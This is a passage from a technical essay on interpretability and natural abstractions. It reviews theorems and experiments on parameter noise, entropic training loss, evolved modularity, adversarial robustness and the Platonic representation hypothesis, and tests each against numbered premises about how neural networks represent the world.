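Premise 4 therefore holds in these networks for one useful property of a representation, the distances between inputs. Premise 5 fails if "robust" refers to input noise or to new samples. But the constraint from parameter noise is gradual. If we stretch the plain network's first unit by a factor of 1.1 and shrink the second by the same factor, the damage from noise rises by less than 2 per cent, while the relative scale of the two units changes by 21 per cent. The result also depends on every weight in a layer receiving noise of the same size. Noise proportional to each weight, which Achille and Soatto used, would penalise the rotation but not the stretch.

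Braun and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with measures of similarity. They let the weights of networks with six inputs, 16 hidden units and two outputs wander at random among the optimal solutions, then used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activity from another's. The accuracy of the predictions depended mainly on which families the two networks came from, and much less on whether they computed the same function. The hidden activity of task-agnostic networks predicted that of other networks well, because it also retains information about the input that their own task doesn't need. Two networks can therefore look similar because both retain most of their input, even if they represent no concepts in common.

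### The same tests in nonlinear networks

Nobody has fully described the equal-loss solutions of general nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues used simulations. They trained networks on 50,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units that replace negative numbers with zero. They trained for 30 passes through the data, starting from small random weights, which tends to produce task-specific representations.

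The first simulation altered a trained network until its hidden activity for 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before. So the freedom to change hidden activity in this way is not limited to linear networks, although keeping the same classes is a looser requirement than keeping exactly the same outputs.

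In the second simulation, they trained eight networks from different random starting points and changed each one in four ways that preserve its outputs:

| Change | How they made it | Under input noise | Under parameter noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Multiply each unit's incoming weights by a constant and divide its outgoing weights by it | Same as original | Worse |
| Nuisance units | Add units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero | Same as original | Worse |
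| Duplication | Copy units and share the outgoing weights among the copies | Same as original | Somewhat worse |
| Unseen directions | Change how the first layer responds to input directions absent from the training data | Worse | Same as original |

With almost no noise, all the versions had the same test error. The duplicated networks tolerated parameter noise better than the other two enlarged versions because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

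This agrees with the linear theory but supports it less than it appears to. Multiplying every unit by the same constant, or copying every unit the same number of times, scales all the similarities equally and leaves their pattern unchanged. The extra damage in those two cases therefore doesn't show that parameter noise selects a particular pattern of similarities. Adding nuisance units does change the pattern, so it is the more relevant test. These units do harm because noise gives their zero outgoing weights small random values, which let irrelevant activity reach the output. None of the four changes resembles a scrambler with extra layers.

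### Training noise as a penalty

Braun and colleagues don't consider how a network would arrive at one family of solutions rather than another. Related work on the Platonic representation hypothesis suggests that the noise and finite steps of stochastic gradient descent may determine which family it reaches. The hypothesis is that large networks come to represent data in similar ways even when their architectures and training data differ. Ziyin and Chuang (2025) prove an idealised version for deep linear networks in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*.

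Their proof replaces the training process with a modified loss. Let η be the step size and L_B the loss on a random batch of data. The entropic loss is

F = L + (η/4) · average |∇L_B|²,

where the average is over batches. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, derive it by asking which loss an infinitely fine descent would have to follow to end up where one ordinary step ends up. We can check the formula on the loss ½w², starting from w = 1 with a step size of 0.1. One ordinary step leads to 0.9. An infinitely fine descent of the same total length leads to 0.9048, because the gradient shrinks along the way. The formula changes the loss to 0.525w², and an infinitely fine descent on that loss leads to 0.9003. The name "entropic" comes from an analogy with thermodynamics, since the extra term measures how far a training step is from being reversible.

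At a minimum of L, the average gradient is zero, but the gradients of individual batches need not be. As we saw in the section on broad minima, they vanish if the network fits every example exactly, and the penalty is then zero all along the valley floor. Ziyin and Chuang avoid this case by assuming noisy labels. The label for input x is y = Vx + ε, where V is a fixed matrix and ε is random noise independent of x. Even the best network is wrong by ε on each example, so the gradients keep fluctuating, and the size of the fluctuations varies along the valley floor.

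The resulting push along the floor is weak. It moves the network by an amount proportional to η² at each step, so halving the step size roughly quadruples the number of steps needed to cover the same distance. The theorem describes only where the network ends up, which is the global minimum of F as η approaches zero.

### Why the penalty aligns two networks

The theorem concerns two deep linear networks, A and B, which can differ in depth and width. Each sits between two further linear layers that stay fixed during training. A and B receive the same underlying examples through different invertible linear transformations, a simple model of showing one network a picture and the other a caption. If every trainable layer is wide enough for the task, then at any global minimum of the entropic loss, every hidden layer of A matches every hidden layer of B up to rotation and overall scale, so their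 similarity matrices are proportional.

Almost no global minimum of the ordinary loss has this property. If we recode a layer of a network that matches B with an invertible matrix T, as in the encrypted twins, the similarity matrix generally changes unless T only rotates, reflects and rescales. For a layer of 100 units, T has 10,000 free parameters, but the choices of T that preserve the match have only 4,951.

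The penalty removes this freedom in much the same way as parameter noise does. In a two-layer network at the bottom of the valley, it is proportional to

average |x|² · average |W₂ᵀε|² + average |ε|² · average |W₁x|².

The first term comes from the first layer's gradients and the second from the second layer's. Shrinking the representation W₁x enlarges the backpropagated error signals W₂ᵀε, and vice versa. The best balance between the two is unique up to rotation.

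The formula also shows why the form of the input doesn't matter. An invertible transformation of the input allows the same representations, because the first layer can undo it. The penalty depends only on the representation and the second layer, apart from an overall scale factor, the average |x|².

In deeper networks, each pair of neighbouring layers has to reach this balance. In the solution, the layers between the first and last trainable layers only rotate and rescale their inputs. Each network therefore has in effect only one hidden representation, which makes it less remarkable that every layer of A matches every layer of B.

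### When the penalty favours flat minima

If the label noise is uncorrelated between outputs and has the same variance σ² in each, the average of |W₂ᵀε|² is σ²|W₂|², and the average of |ε|² is σ² times the number of outputs. The penalty is then σ² times the trace of the Hessian, so the entropic term favors flatness and selects the same representation, up to scale, as robustness to parameter noise.

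When the label noise is unequal, the network with the lowest penalty is not the one with the lowest trace. In the earlier task of copying two whitened numbers, suppose the noise has a variance of 1 in the first label and 0.01 in the second. By Ziyin and colleagues' formula, the lowest-penalty network has a trace of about 18.7, while the flattest network still has a trace of 8. If the second variance is 0.0001, the lowest-penalty network's trace rises to about 146, and it grows without limit as the noise becomes more unequal.

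This happens because the noisier label produces larger errors, which backpropagate through the second layer. The penalty is smallest when that layer has a small weight for the noisy output, so the first layer must compensate by representing the corresponding number on a larger scale. With noise variances of 1 and 0.01, the network represents the first number on a scale about 3.2 times larger than the second.

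Ziyin and colleagues tested this by training small linear networks with two inputs, ten hidden units and two outputs for 40,000 steps. Training ended in flatter minima when the label noise was more nearly equal. A network with two hidden layers of nonlinear units showed the same trend. The researchers expect unequal noise to be common in language modelling, where a word like "the" is often easy to predict and a noun is often hard. This weakens premise 2 as a general claim, because noise and finite steps can lead training to a sharper minimum than the one it started near.

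### What breaks the alignment

Ziyin and Chuang discuss several cases where their result fails. With infinitely small steps, the penalty disappears and the layers keep their initial imbalance, so the representations of A and B depend on their starting points. A network stuck at a saddle point, where it has learned only part of the task, also cannot match one that has learned all of it. The matching solution can also be too sharp to reach, because gradient descent cannot settle where the curvature exceeds the limit set by the step size.

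The most awkward of these failures for the conjecture occurs under weight decay, which helped to exclude the stretched twin. Suppose a network must output two numbers, but the second is supplied in units that make it 100 times too large. Weight decay splits the correction evenly between two layers, so each layer divides the second number by 10, and the representation contains it at 10 times its proper size. A network that receives both numbers in the proper units represents them on the same scale. The two networks therefore differ in which inputs they represent as close together. With equal label noise, the entropic term would lead both networks to represent the two numbers on the same scale.

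This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' findings. A minimum weight-norm solution is task-specific because its training data determine its similarity matrix. But those data include the form of the inputs, so networks that receive the same information in different forms can all be task-specific and still have different similarity matrices.

Changing the form of the labels breaks the alignment too. If we express one of the two labels in centimetres instead of metres, the entropic term makes the network represent that number on a scale 100 times larger relative to the other. Changing the input units does not have this effect because the first layer can undo the change, whereas changing the label units alters how much each error adds to the loss.

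### Two networks trained on digits

Ziyin and colleagues tested the alignment on MNIST with pairs of six-layer networks with 128 units per hidden layer. They trained one network in each pair on the ordinary images and the other on images transformed by a random matrix, both for five passes through the data. They then compared the similarity matrices of the networks' layers on test images. They report that every layer of one network became perfectly aligned with every layer of the other, and that the layers matched the raw images much less closely. This happened both in linear networks and in networks that used tanh, a smooth nonlinear function.

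The tanh result is encouraging because the theorem doesn't cover nonlinear networks, but the experiment doesn't show that the entropic term caused the alignment. The networks used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, while the theorem assumes a single step size. Both networks also learned the same ten labels, and any two networks that group images by digit will have similarity matrices that look alike, whatever caused the grouping. Training the second network on a different classification of the same images would have helped to separate the effect of the entropic term from that of the shared labels.

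Ziyin and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by training pairs of two-layer networks, linear and nonlinear, to imitate another network. Batch size made little difference to the alignment under either plain stochastic gradient descent or Adam, but strong weight decay removed it. The theory predicts both results. In the nonlinear networks, the rise in alignment during training followed the fall in the entropic term more closely than the fall in the loss.

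### From alignment to natural latents

Parameter noise and training noise both fix the distances between representations, at least in linear networks, whereas the theorems about capable agents leave the encoding completely free. A rotation can still mix the quantities across units, so neither kind of noise gives each quantity its own unit. The two noise theorems don't cover nonlinear scramblers, because linear layers cannot build them.

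Braun and colleagues prove that a representation reflects its task, and Ziyin and Chuang prove that one network's representation matches another's. A natural latent has to satisfy conditions on the environment. Neither theorem includes those conditions, so both results could hold for networks trained only to report the seventeenth flip of a coin.

The alignment theorem also assumes that the two networks' inputs are invertible transformations of each other, so both networks have exactly the same information about each example. Natural latents, however, are meant to explain agreement between observers with different information, such as two observers of different chunks of a gas. These observers can agree about the temperature only because each can determine it from their own chunk alone, which is what the redundancy condition requires. Ziyin and Chuang acknowledge that alignment generally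 fails when each network's input has features of its own that affect the labels.

Choosing a better task improves the content of the representation but not its scale. Suppose the labels are another part of the world, so that the network predicts X₂ from X₁. Let X₁ be two independent numbers, each with variance 1, and let X₂ be a noisy copy of them, with noise variance 1 on the first and 0.01 on the second. X₂ alone determines the second number to within about 0.1, but the first only to within about 0.7, so the second is much closer to satisfying redundancy. Yet this is the copying task with unequal label noise, in which the entropic term leads the network to represent the first number on a scale 3.2 times larger than the second. Looking for natural abstractions among the largest components of this representation would therefore rank the two numbers in the wrong order.

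## Changing goals and adversarial training in experiments

Robust behaviour cannot rule out an encrypted twin, a network that behaves identically but encrypts its internal representation. However, among networks that behave identically, evolution and gradient descent reach some more easily than others, and can adapt some more quickly when conditions change. Experiments can therefore find regularities that the theorems about robust agents don't guarantee. The most relevant experiments use either simulated evolution under changing goals or adversarial training, in which an image network learns from pictures altered to mislead it.

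### Goals that share subgoals

Living things are modular at many scales. For example, biologists can turn a fly's antennae into legs by manipulating particular genes. Simulated evolution usually produces tangled systems instead, as Wentworth notes in *Evolution of Modularity*, a summary of a textbook chapter by the biologist Uri Alon. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon attributed the difference to goals that change over time but keep many of the same subgoals.

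Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved logic circuits towards a goal, which was to compute a particular function. When the goal stayed fixed, the circuits were highly non-modular. When the goal changed every 20 generations, with only one or two of its parts replaced each time, the circuits became modular, and their modules matched the parts of the goals. For example, the goal might change from "exactly one of a and b is true, and exactly one of c and d is true" to the same two conditions joined by "or". The circuits also reached a given performance much faster than under a fixed goal, even though they had to keep changing their behaviour.

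A second experiment used small neural networks with an artificial retina of eight pixels. Some patterns on the left half counted as a left object, and some on the right half as a right object. When the networks always had to report whether both objects were present, the networks that evolved had no clear modules. When the goal alternated between "both" and "either", they evolved a module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers, so only the final part had to change when the goal did.

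The usual measure of modularity in this research is a score called Q. It is the share of connections that lie inside modules minus the share expected from random wiring, and a program divides the network into modules in the way that makes Q highest. If a network has two equal modules and 90 per cent of its connections lie inside them, Q is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Q measures wiring, so it doesn't show what the modules represent or whether they exchange encrypted messages.

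The robustness in these experiments differs from the kind in the theorems about capable agents. The network receives no signal indicating which goal applies, so no fixed network can satisfy both the "both" goal and the "either" goal. Selection instead favours lineages that need few mutations to switch between them. This pressure acts on the network's internal structure, so it could in principle distinguish a network from its encrypted twin.

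### Whether alternation favours a plain encoding

Changing goals can affect what a system learns by adding conditions it must satisfy. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) studied a model simple enough to solve by hand in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*. An even simpler example shows one way this can work. Suppose a unit outputs ax + by, and the first goal requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 1). Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches a = b = ½, which mixes the two inputs. If the goal then changes to an output of 1 for the input (1, −1), gradient descent moves to a = 1 and b = 0, which satisfies both goals and ignores the second input. Training on both examples together would give the same result, so alternating the goals adds nothing here.

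In the retina task, alternation could matter more, but alternating between whether both objects are present and whether either is gives the plain final stage no advantage. Let L and R be 1 when the left and right objects are present, and 0 otherwise. A plain network can add L and R and compare the sum with a threshold of 1.5 for "both" or 0.5 for "either", so it needs to change only the threshold to switch goals. A twin that stores L and X, where X is 1 if exactly one object is present, can check whether L − X exceeds 0.5 for "both" and whether L + X does for "either". It also needs only one change, to the sign of the weight on X.

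A wider set of goals would distinguish the two networks. If the goal sometimes became "an object on the right", the plain network could output R directly. The twin would have to compute whether exactly one of L and X is 1. No single threshold unit can do that, so the twin would need extra components or a different encoding.

This may help explain a failed replication. *Selection Theorems: Modularity* collects posts from a project that McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq began at AI Safety Camp in 2022, with Wentworth as mentor. They tried to repeat the retina experiment and got non-modular networks under both fixed and alternating goals, across a range of mutation rates, selection strategies and population sizes. The replication was not exact, because their method of choosing parents was simpler than the original and they had not yet tried the logic circuits. But they reasonably thought that an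 effect as general as the 2005 paper suggested should survive such differences.

They suspected that repeated switching between the same two goals favours a tangled network tuned to that particular switch, so they proposed drawing goals from a large set with shared subgoals and never showing the network the same goal twice. A reader tried something similar with gradient descent, using images that each contained two handwritten digits, x and y. Some networks learned to predict x + y, while others learned ax + by with a and b varying during training. The reader then replaced one digit and measured how much the network's internal activity changed, relative to its size. In a network with a separate part for each digit, much of the activity should stay the same. The change averaged about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with the varying one, over about four runs of each. This is weak but encouraging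 evidence, and the reader was not satisfied with the measure.

Studies of simulated gene networks have also had mixed results. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, alternating targets did not increase modularity under any combination of parameters, nor did alternating only half of the target. An earlier study that did find modularity had presented its partly overlapping targets simultaneously. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* describes a similar arrangement, in which selection first favoured one pattern of gene activity and then networks that could produce two. Modularity increased more when random disturbances altered the networks' starting states. Selection for robustness to these disturbances, which are something like input noise, strengthened an existing pressure towards modularity but did not replace it.

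### A cost on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, offered a rival explanation for modularity that doesn't require changing goals. Connections take resources to build and maintain, so organisms with fewer and shorter ones have an advantage. Modularity could be a by-product of selection for fewer, shorter connections.

The experiment used the same eight-pixel retina, with the fixed goal of reporting whether both objects were present. It compared two conditions, each with 50 trials of 25,000 generations and a population of 1,000. In one, selection depended only on performance. In the other, it also depended on the total squared length of the connections, but only 25 per cent of the time, so that performance mattered more. To test adaptation, further networks were evolved to perfect performance before the goal was switched.

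| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with separate units that answered the left and right subproblems perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median performance | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

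The separate units are the most useful result for the conjecture because they are evidence of what the network represents, not only of how it is wired. They meet the strongest standard for representation, which requires a separate part for each quantity, but they appeared in fewer than half of the trials. The faster adaptation is harder to interpret because the connection cost still applied after the switch.

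Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly throughout the range, including many that were not modular. This supports premise 1 in an evolved system, because performance did not determine the structure and another pressure did. Networks did not become modular when mutations were ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one, so the pressure had to come from selection.

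Alternating goals also produced modular networks in Clune and colleagues' own simulations, as they had in Kashtan and Alon's. At its strongest, the effect was about as large as that of a connection cost with a fixed goal, but it weakened when the goals changed slowly. Modularity was highest when alternating goals were combined with a connection cost. Alternation can therefore produce modularity on this task, though the 2022 replication failure suggests that the effect depends on details of the simulation.

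A connection cost is a different selection pressure from broadness or robustness to a changing environment, so its success doesn't support Wentworth's mechanism. But a connection cost can exclude encodings that broadness permits. Among the copying networks, the plain network and the stretched twin each have four non-zero weights, while the rotated twin has eight. A connection cost therefore rules out the rotation but not the stretch, and selecting for a low Hessian trace does the reverse. A connection cost would also penalise a scrambler for its extra layers. Selecting for both a low trace and few connections would leave only the plain network and versions that reorder its units or change their signs.

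*Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) lists other explanations for modularity that have worked in simulations, including interference between patterns of activity and noise in how genes produce an organism. The noise explanation is closer to Wentworth's first argument, since noise in development resembles small random changes to a network's parameters. Connection costs may also explain hierarchy. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that networks without a connection cost did not evolve a hierarchy even when the task had one, while networks with a cost became modular and hierarchical.

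Similar penalties can also produce modules in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), increasing the connection cost produced separate modules for horizontal and vertical navigation. The modules had the same structure across random starting points in two of the tasks, but a third task produced two different structures. Performance collapsed once the penalty passed a certain strength. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) links modularity to a penalty motivated by noise and reports that modular connectivity promotes robustness. This reverses the order in premise 5, where robustness comes first.

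### A modular environment

Wentworth concludes from Kashtan and Alon's work that modularity in a system evolves to match modularity in its environment. In October 2021, he stated that this assumes the environment is modular. He expected the environment's modularity to follow from his natural abstraction hypothesis, because the small summaries through which distant parts of the world affect one another would also be the interfaces between parts that can change separately.

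His examples are plausible. An animal may encounter new food without needing to breathe differently, and it has separate organs for eating and breathing. The tasks of a ribosome, which builds proteins in a cell, hardly vary, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. Clune and colleagues cite a study in which the modularity of bacterial metabolic networks correlated with how often the bacteria's environments changed. But they point out that nobody knows how many natural environments change in a modular way, or whether they change often enough to matter.

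The simulations can't settle this because the experimenters chose goals with shared parts. Defining such goals is also difficult. McDougall and colleagues proposed calling a change modular if some network can adapt to it by altering only one of its modules. A commenter pointed out that if a network needs only a tenth of its parameters to perform a task, we can count that tenth as the module, which makes every change modular under this definition.

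Subgoals also need not be natural abstractions. Clune and colleagues tested their networks on all 256 possible retina patterns. If every pattern is equally common, the pixels are independent, so the only natural latent over them is a constant. The concept "an object on the left" is useful because the experimenters' goals refer to it, not because it summarises information shared by different parts of the image. The modules that evolved in this task therefore support the claim that selection can match a network's structure to its goals, but they don't support premise 6.

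### What adversarial training makes similar

Adversarial training imposes a more familiar kind of robustness. For each training picture, a program searches for the change of size at most ε that raises the loss most. The network then learns to classify the altered picture correctly. Researchers often measure the size of a change by squaring the change in every pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, a change of size ε = 3 spread evenly would alter each value by less than 0.01.

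Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) reported in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* that image networks with different architectures become more similar as their adversarial robustness increases. They concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations. According to *a better index of similarity*, an introduction to the work, making one architecture more robust made it more similar to every other architecture, regardless of how robust the other was.

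A key part of their evidence used linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let R and R′ contain two networks' responses to the same images, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's average. Then

CKA = |R′ᵀR|² / (|RᵀR| · |R′ᵀR′|),

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling a representation doesn't change it. The plain copying network and its rotated twin therefore have a CKA of 1. The plain network and the stretched twin have a CKA of about 0.71, because the stretch distorts distances. Between ten binary digits and their scrambled version, the score is 0 if all the numbers are equally common.

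A high CKA is thus evidence that two networks arrange their information in related ways. It is closest to the middle standard for representation, which requires a linear read-out and similar distances. It does not test whether separate units represent separate quantities, and it compares networks with each other rather than with abstractions in the environment.

Correlated features in photographs can inflate the similarity score. If one network recognises dogs by their fur and another by their ears, both will respond to the same pictures and look similar. Jones and colleagues tried to remove this confound with image inversion. They took a picture from a different class than a target picture and adjusted it until one network represented the two in nearly the same way. The altered picture should then share with the target only the features that this network uses. A second network that relies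 on different features should represent the two pictures differently. By this test, different architectures were much less similar than earlier measurements had suggested, but their similarity still rose with robustness.

Inversion may itself introduce a confound. Tiny changes to a picture can greatly alter an ordinary network's representation, so its inverted pictures look almost identical to the starting pictures, and another network may not respond to the difference. A robust network's representation changes little under tiny alterations, so inversion has to make changes large enough to affect other networks too. Some of the increase in similarity could therefore come from robustness itself, even if the networks' features had not converged much.

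### Retests and the classifier

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, retested the claim with CKA and three other measures. One of these, Jaccard similarity, compares which ten images each network represents as closest to a given image. They used ImageNet1k and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, as well as CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The limit ε ranged from 0 to 3 on the ImageNet datasets and from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10. They compared the networks' penultimate layers, which feed the final classifier.

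On ImageNet1k, similarity rose with robustness by all four measures, so the result does not depend on CKA. On the other two datasets, only Jaccard similarity correlated significantly with robustness when the networks saw ordinary pictures. On inverted pictures, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets. This is good evidence that robustness affects how similarly networks respond to the features they use, but the broader claim of a universal representation does not hold up. The ImageNet1k networks came from another group's public release, while Klabunde and colleagues trained most of the others themselves, so differences in training may account for some of the difference between datasets.

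Unlike their representations, the networks' predictions became less alike as robustness increased: on ordinary pictures, more robust networks chose the same class less often. Robust networks are usually less accurate, which creates more room for disagreement, but they agreed far less often than their differences in accuracy would allow. For the most robust ImageNet1k networks, three of the four measures gave higher similarity on pictures where the predictions disagreed.

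Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final classifier. They replaced it in the most robust networks with a new linear layer and trained only that layer for 30 passes through ImageNet1k. Most pairs of these networks then agreed more than either the original robust networks or ordinary ones did, although the new layers made the networks less accurate and less robust. The original classifiers therefore had similar representations available but used them differently.

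Robust training made the networks' representations more similar but their predictions on ordinary pictures less similar, so the representations probably didn't converge only because the networks came to compute the same function. The adversarial loss is the same for encrypted twins, so a preference for one encoding must come from something else in training, such as the starting weights, the step size, weight decay or the architecture. Adversarial training may restrict which features a network can use, while these other factors determine how it encodes them. One could test this directly by scrambling a layer of a robust network, adding a layer that unscrambles it, and checking whether further training restores a plain encoding.

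*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) provides some independent support with a different measure. It tests whether image changes that barely affect one network's representation also barely affect another's. On CIFAR-10, ResNets and VGGs shared many more of these invariances after adversarial training. The increase also appeared when one ResNet was trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and another on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, so identical labels can't explain all of the convergence. However, the two datasets contain similar kinds of images, and shared invariances don't show that the networks encode the remaining information in the same way.

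### Noise, attacks and recognisable features

Other kinds of input robustness can favour different representations. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) studied units that respond mainly to one class. They scored each unit's selectivity as the difference between its average response to the class it responds to most and its average response to the other classes, divided by the sum of the two averages. A unit that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.3 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They raised or lowered selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss.

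Lower selectivity made networks more robust to ordinary corruptions of their inputs. For one ResNet on small ImageNet pictures, average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 13.5 to 17 per cent, and accuracy improved for all 15 types of corruption. But lowering selectivity also made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial changes, while raising it made them less so. Leavitt and Morcos also found that training with AugMix, a method that improves robustness to ordinary corruptions, slightly lowered selectivity.

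Premise 5 therefore needs to specify the kind of robustness, even when every change is a small change to an image. Ordinary corruptions favoured information spread over many units, while adversarial changes favoured units devoted to particular classes. Neither result shows that each natural abstraction has its own unit, because selectivity is measured only for the classes in the training labels. A unit that reliably detected fur could have a low selectivity score if many of those classes had fur.

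Robust networks seem to use features that people can recognise. In examples from Klabunde and colleagues, inverting an ordinary network left the starting picture almost unchanged to the eye, while inverting a robust one added recognisable parts of the target. When the target was a fish against a dark background, inverting two robust architectures added its fins and texture but not the background. A few pictures can't replace a test of whether people can identify the features or judge similarity as the networks do. The networks also learned from labels that people had chosen, so part of any match with human concepts could come from the labels rather than robustness.

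## Whether trained networks converge, and on what

If premise 6 is right, networks that different people train in different ways should represent the world similarly, and they should share information that many parts of the world have in common. Researchers have often measured how similar networks' representations are, but have rarely tested whether the shared content meets the conditions for a natural latent. Networks can also agree for reasons that have little to do with the structure of the world.

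### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Quanta Magazine (2026) traces the current debate to a 2021 paper on image networks, which described an "Anna Karenina scenario" in which all successful networks are alike. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) went further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposing that networks with different training data, objectives and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave. In this analogy, a picture and its caption are two shadows of the same event, and better networks recover more of the event.

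Huh and colleagues compare two networks by finding the k inputs that each network represents as closest to a given input. They calculate the fraction of these k inputs that the two networks share, then average it over all the inputs. This mutual nearest-neighbour score runs from 0 to 1. It can also compare a vision model with a language model, if the first is given pictures and the second is given their captions.

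Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Models that solved more tasks from a standard collection had more similar representations than weaker models did. They then compared vision models with language models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models, but the alignment score reached only 0.16. They left open whether this meant strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

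### What a score of 0.16 means

The comparison used 1,024 captioned pictures and the ten nearest neighbours of each. Two unrelated representations would share 10/1,023 of their neighbours on average, a score of about 0.01. The reported score of 0.16 is far above chance, even allowing for the researchers' choice of the best match among many pairs of layers.

This is evidence against heavy encryption. In the plain ten-digit code from the earlier example, a number's ten nearest neighbours differ from it in one digit. The scrambler makes those neighbours differ from it in nine digits, so the score between the plain and scrambled codes is 0. If every trained network scrambled its inputs in its own way, scores between networks would stay close to chance.

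But a score of 0.16 doesn't require much agreement. Suppose two networks sort the 1,024 pictures into the same 16 groups of 64, but arrange the pictures within each group in unrelated ways. Each picture's ten neighbours are then a random draw from the other 63 in its group, and the expected score is 10/63, or about 0.16. The networks need to share only four bits of information about each picture. The score doesn't show what those four bits describe. It also doesn't show whether either network has separate units for them, because rotating a representation doesn't change which pictures are neighbours.

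Comparing a vision model with a language model is still a better test of premise 6 than comparing two vision models. One receives only a picture and the other only its caption, so their representations can align only through information that the picture and caption share. This is close to the redundancy condition for a natural latent. Huh and colleagues also found that more detailed captions led to better alignment, as we would expect if the amount of shared information limits alignment.

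The mediation condition remains untested. The shared neighbours might reflect only a small part of what a picture and its caption share, just as the majority result reflects only a small part of what two batches of coin flips share. The captions also depend on what people chose to mention, so the agreement may partly reflect human interests.

### Correcting for width and depth

Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. One cause is width. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors, each made of d independent numbers with equal variance, linear CKA (the measure used to compare adversarially trained networks) is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.5 if each representation has 1,024 units and 0.89 if each has 8,192. Real representations have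 fewer independent directions, so the effect is smaller, but it still makes wide networks look more alike.

Depth also inflates similarity scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so a high score by chance is more likely.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the inputs, so that each picture was paired with the wrong caption, and repeating the entire analysis, including the search for the best layers. They set the zero of the corrected scale near the top of the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85.

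The Aristotelian representation hypothesis holds that networks are becoming more alike in which inputs they represent as neighbours, but not in the distances between those inputs. It is weaker than the Platonic representation hypothesis, because networks with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but networks with the same neighbours can have different distances.

The correction seems sound, and it also affects how we should use the results from linear networks. Ziyin and Chuang's theorem predicts that two networks' whole similarity matrices will match up to scale, but large models show little sign of that. The theorem assumes that both networks receive equivalent inputs, and a caption omits most of what is in a picture, so the mismatch doesn't refute it. Still, the theorem doesn't explain the convergence that researchers observe.

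*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) raises the further problem that comparisons of local and global similarity have changed the kind of measure along with the scale. The local measures use relations between inputs, while the global ones depend on the geometry of the representation. The networks might therefore disagree about sizes and angles at every scale, not only at large scales. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what representations are supposed to converge to.

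### Other explanations for convergence

Shared training data is the simplest alternative explanation for convergence. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and image collections contain what people like to photograph. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that current systems are converging on the statistics of a human-scale world, filtered through human instruments and theories, rather than on the objects of reality. On this view, a learner trained on different data might find other summaries just as useful.

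The breadth of the data may matter as well as its source. Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and Marsili (2024), in *Abstraction requires breadth*, trained Deep Belief Networks, an older architecture, on datasets of differing breadth. As the data became broader, the deep layers approached a theoretical model that doesn't depend on the details of any dataset. This is a rival to Wentworth's explanation, because it attributes abstraction to the breadth of the training data rather than the breadth of the minimum.

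The training objective can also determine a representation directly. Huh and colleagues analyse contrastive learning, in which a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. For an ideal learner of this kind, the inner product of two representations equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))].

If snow and sledges each appear in 1 per cent of scenes and together in 0.5 per cent, they co-occur 50 times as often as they would by chance, and the natural logarithm of 50 is about 3.9. Two learners that reach this ideal have the same similarity matrix, so their representations match up to rotation. The argument does not rely on broad minima or robust strategies. The loss applies directly to the representation, so stretching it or scrambling it nonlinearly would generally raise the loss.

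The proof that pictures and text lead to the same matrix assumes that a picture or a text alone completely determines the underlying event. Under this assumption, the natural latent over a picture and its caption is the entire event. Convergence in this idealised world therefore doesn't show that learners pick out small summaries, which is the more interesting part of Wentworth's claim.

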